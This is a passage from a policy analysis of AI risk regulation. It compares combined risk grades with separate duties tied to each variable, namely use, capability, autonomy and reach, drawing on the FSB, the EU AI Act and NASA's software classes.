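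Data Sense, in its response to the FSB's consultation, warned that the practices were worded so broadly that institutions could apply them inconsistently. Developers also define basic terms differently. Lassiter and Bent point out that OpenAI defines agents as systems that independently accomplish tasks for a user, while Anthropic emphasises that the model directs its own processes and use of tools. Two banks using different definitions could put the same product under different controls. The scales can also use the same term differently, since "consultant" describes the AI at the second level of Morris and colleagues' scale but the user at the third level of Feng and colleagues'.

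There is also little evidence about how much each variable should count. Car engineers can add their ratings because the steps have rough numerical meanings. No comparable data show whether risk doubles or rises a hundredfold when an AI agent needs approval for only some of its actions instead of all of them. Canada's deduction of 15 percent and the equal steps in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy matrix are workable conventions, but different conventions would produce different grades.

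Severity can also have the largest effect on the result. In the military matrix, excluding software with no safety impact, moving from catastrophic to negligible severity changes the index by 2.25 points on average, while moving from autonomous to influential software changes it by 1.5. At negligible severity, the degree of control does not affect the index.

AI agents may pose the reverse problem, because a cautious assessor would put nearly all those with internet access and a company's passwords in the catastrophic column. Such an agent could plausibly cause a loss of $10 million. Severity would then not distinguish between these agents, and the grade would depend only on control. The column also has no upper limit, so an accident that kills one person gets the same rating as a pandemic. Frontier developers could not use it without adding categories for much larger disasters.

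Combined grades make the law less predictable too. A company selling a CV scorer might have to wait for test results and customer numbers to learn the product's grade, which could change when a customer connected a new tool. The AI Act avoids much of this uncertainty by applying the mixed criteria of Article 7(2) only when the Commission decides which uses to list. Certainty matters less for the FSB's practices because they are voluntary.

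### Separate duties for each variable

Regulators can attach separate duties to each variable instead of merging the variables into one grade. A use that affects people's livelihoods would require accuracy checks, explanations and appeals. A dangerous capability would require protection of the model's weights and safeguards against misuse. A high degree of autonomy would require activity logs, restricted access and a way to stop the system. A very large number of users would require independent audits of the system's effects on the population.

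NASA's software rules partly combine variables. NASA sorts software into six classes, mainly by use, from human spaceflight systems to ordinary office programs, and separately considers whether the software is safety-critical. The EU also uses several variables, though nobody designed its rules as one scheme. The AI Act's tiers depend on use, its rules for models with systemic risk depend mostly on capability, and the Digital Services Act's extra duties depend on reach. The EU has no separate tier for agency, which appears only as one factor among many in provisions such as Annex XIII of the AI Act.

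Layering avoids weighting the variables, so nobody has to decide how much autonomy equals how much capability. It also assigns each duty to someone who can fulfil it. Suppose a bank builds a loan agent on another company's model. The developer can protect the model's weights but doesn't know the bank's customers. The bank can arrange appeals and decide which actions need approval, but it can't retrain the model. Both companies could learn from a combined grade that the agent was dangerous, but neither could learn from it what to do.

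This approach keeps some of the drawbacks of combining variables. A small firm might have to meet several sets of duties, and two layers could both require human oversight in slightly different forms. Each threshold would still need a defensible level. A layer also doesn't protect anyone from the systems it excludes. For example, a duty based on autonomy would have made no difference at Hugging Face if it had applied only to products on the market.

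Danger that arises only from a combination of variables is harder to address. A moderately capable agent with moderate autonomy might stay below the thresholds for both capability and autonomy, yet still be able to shut down a hospital's computers if it had the administrator's password. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems addresses one such case, because it applies only when several conditions hold together. Lawmakers could add a few similar joint triggers where they can describe a specific route to severe harm, and base each other duty on a single variable.
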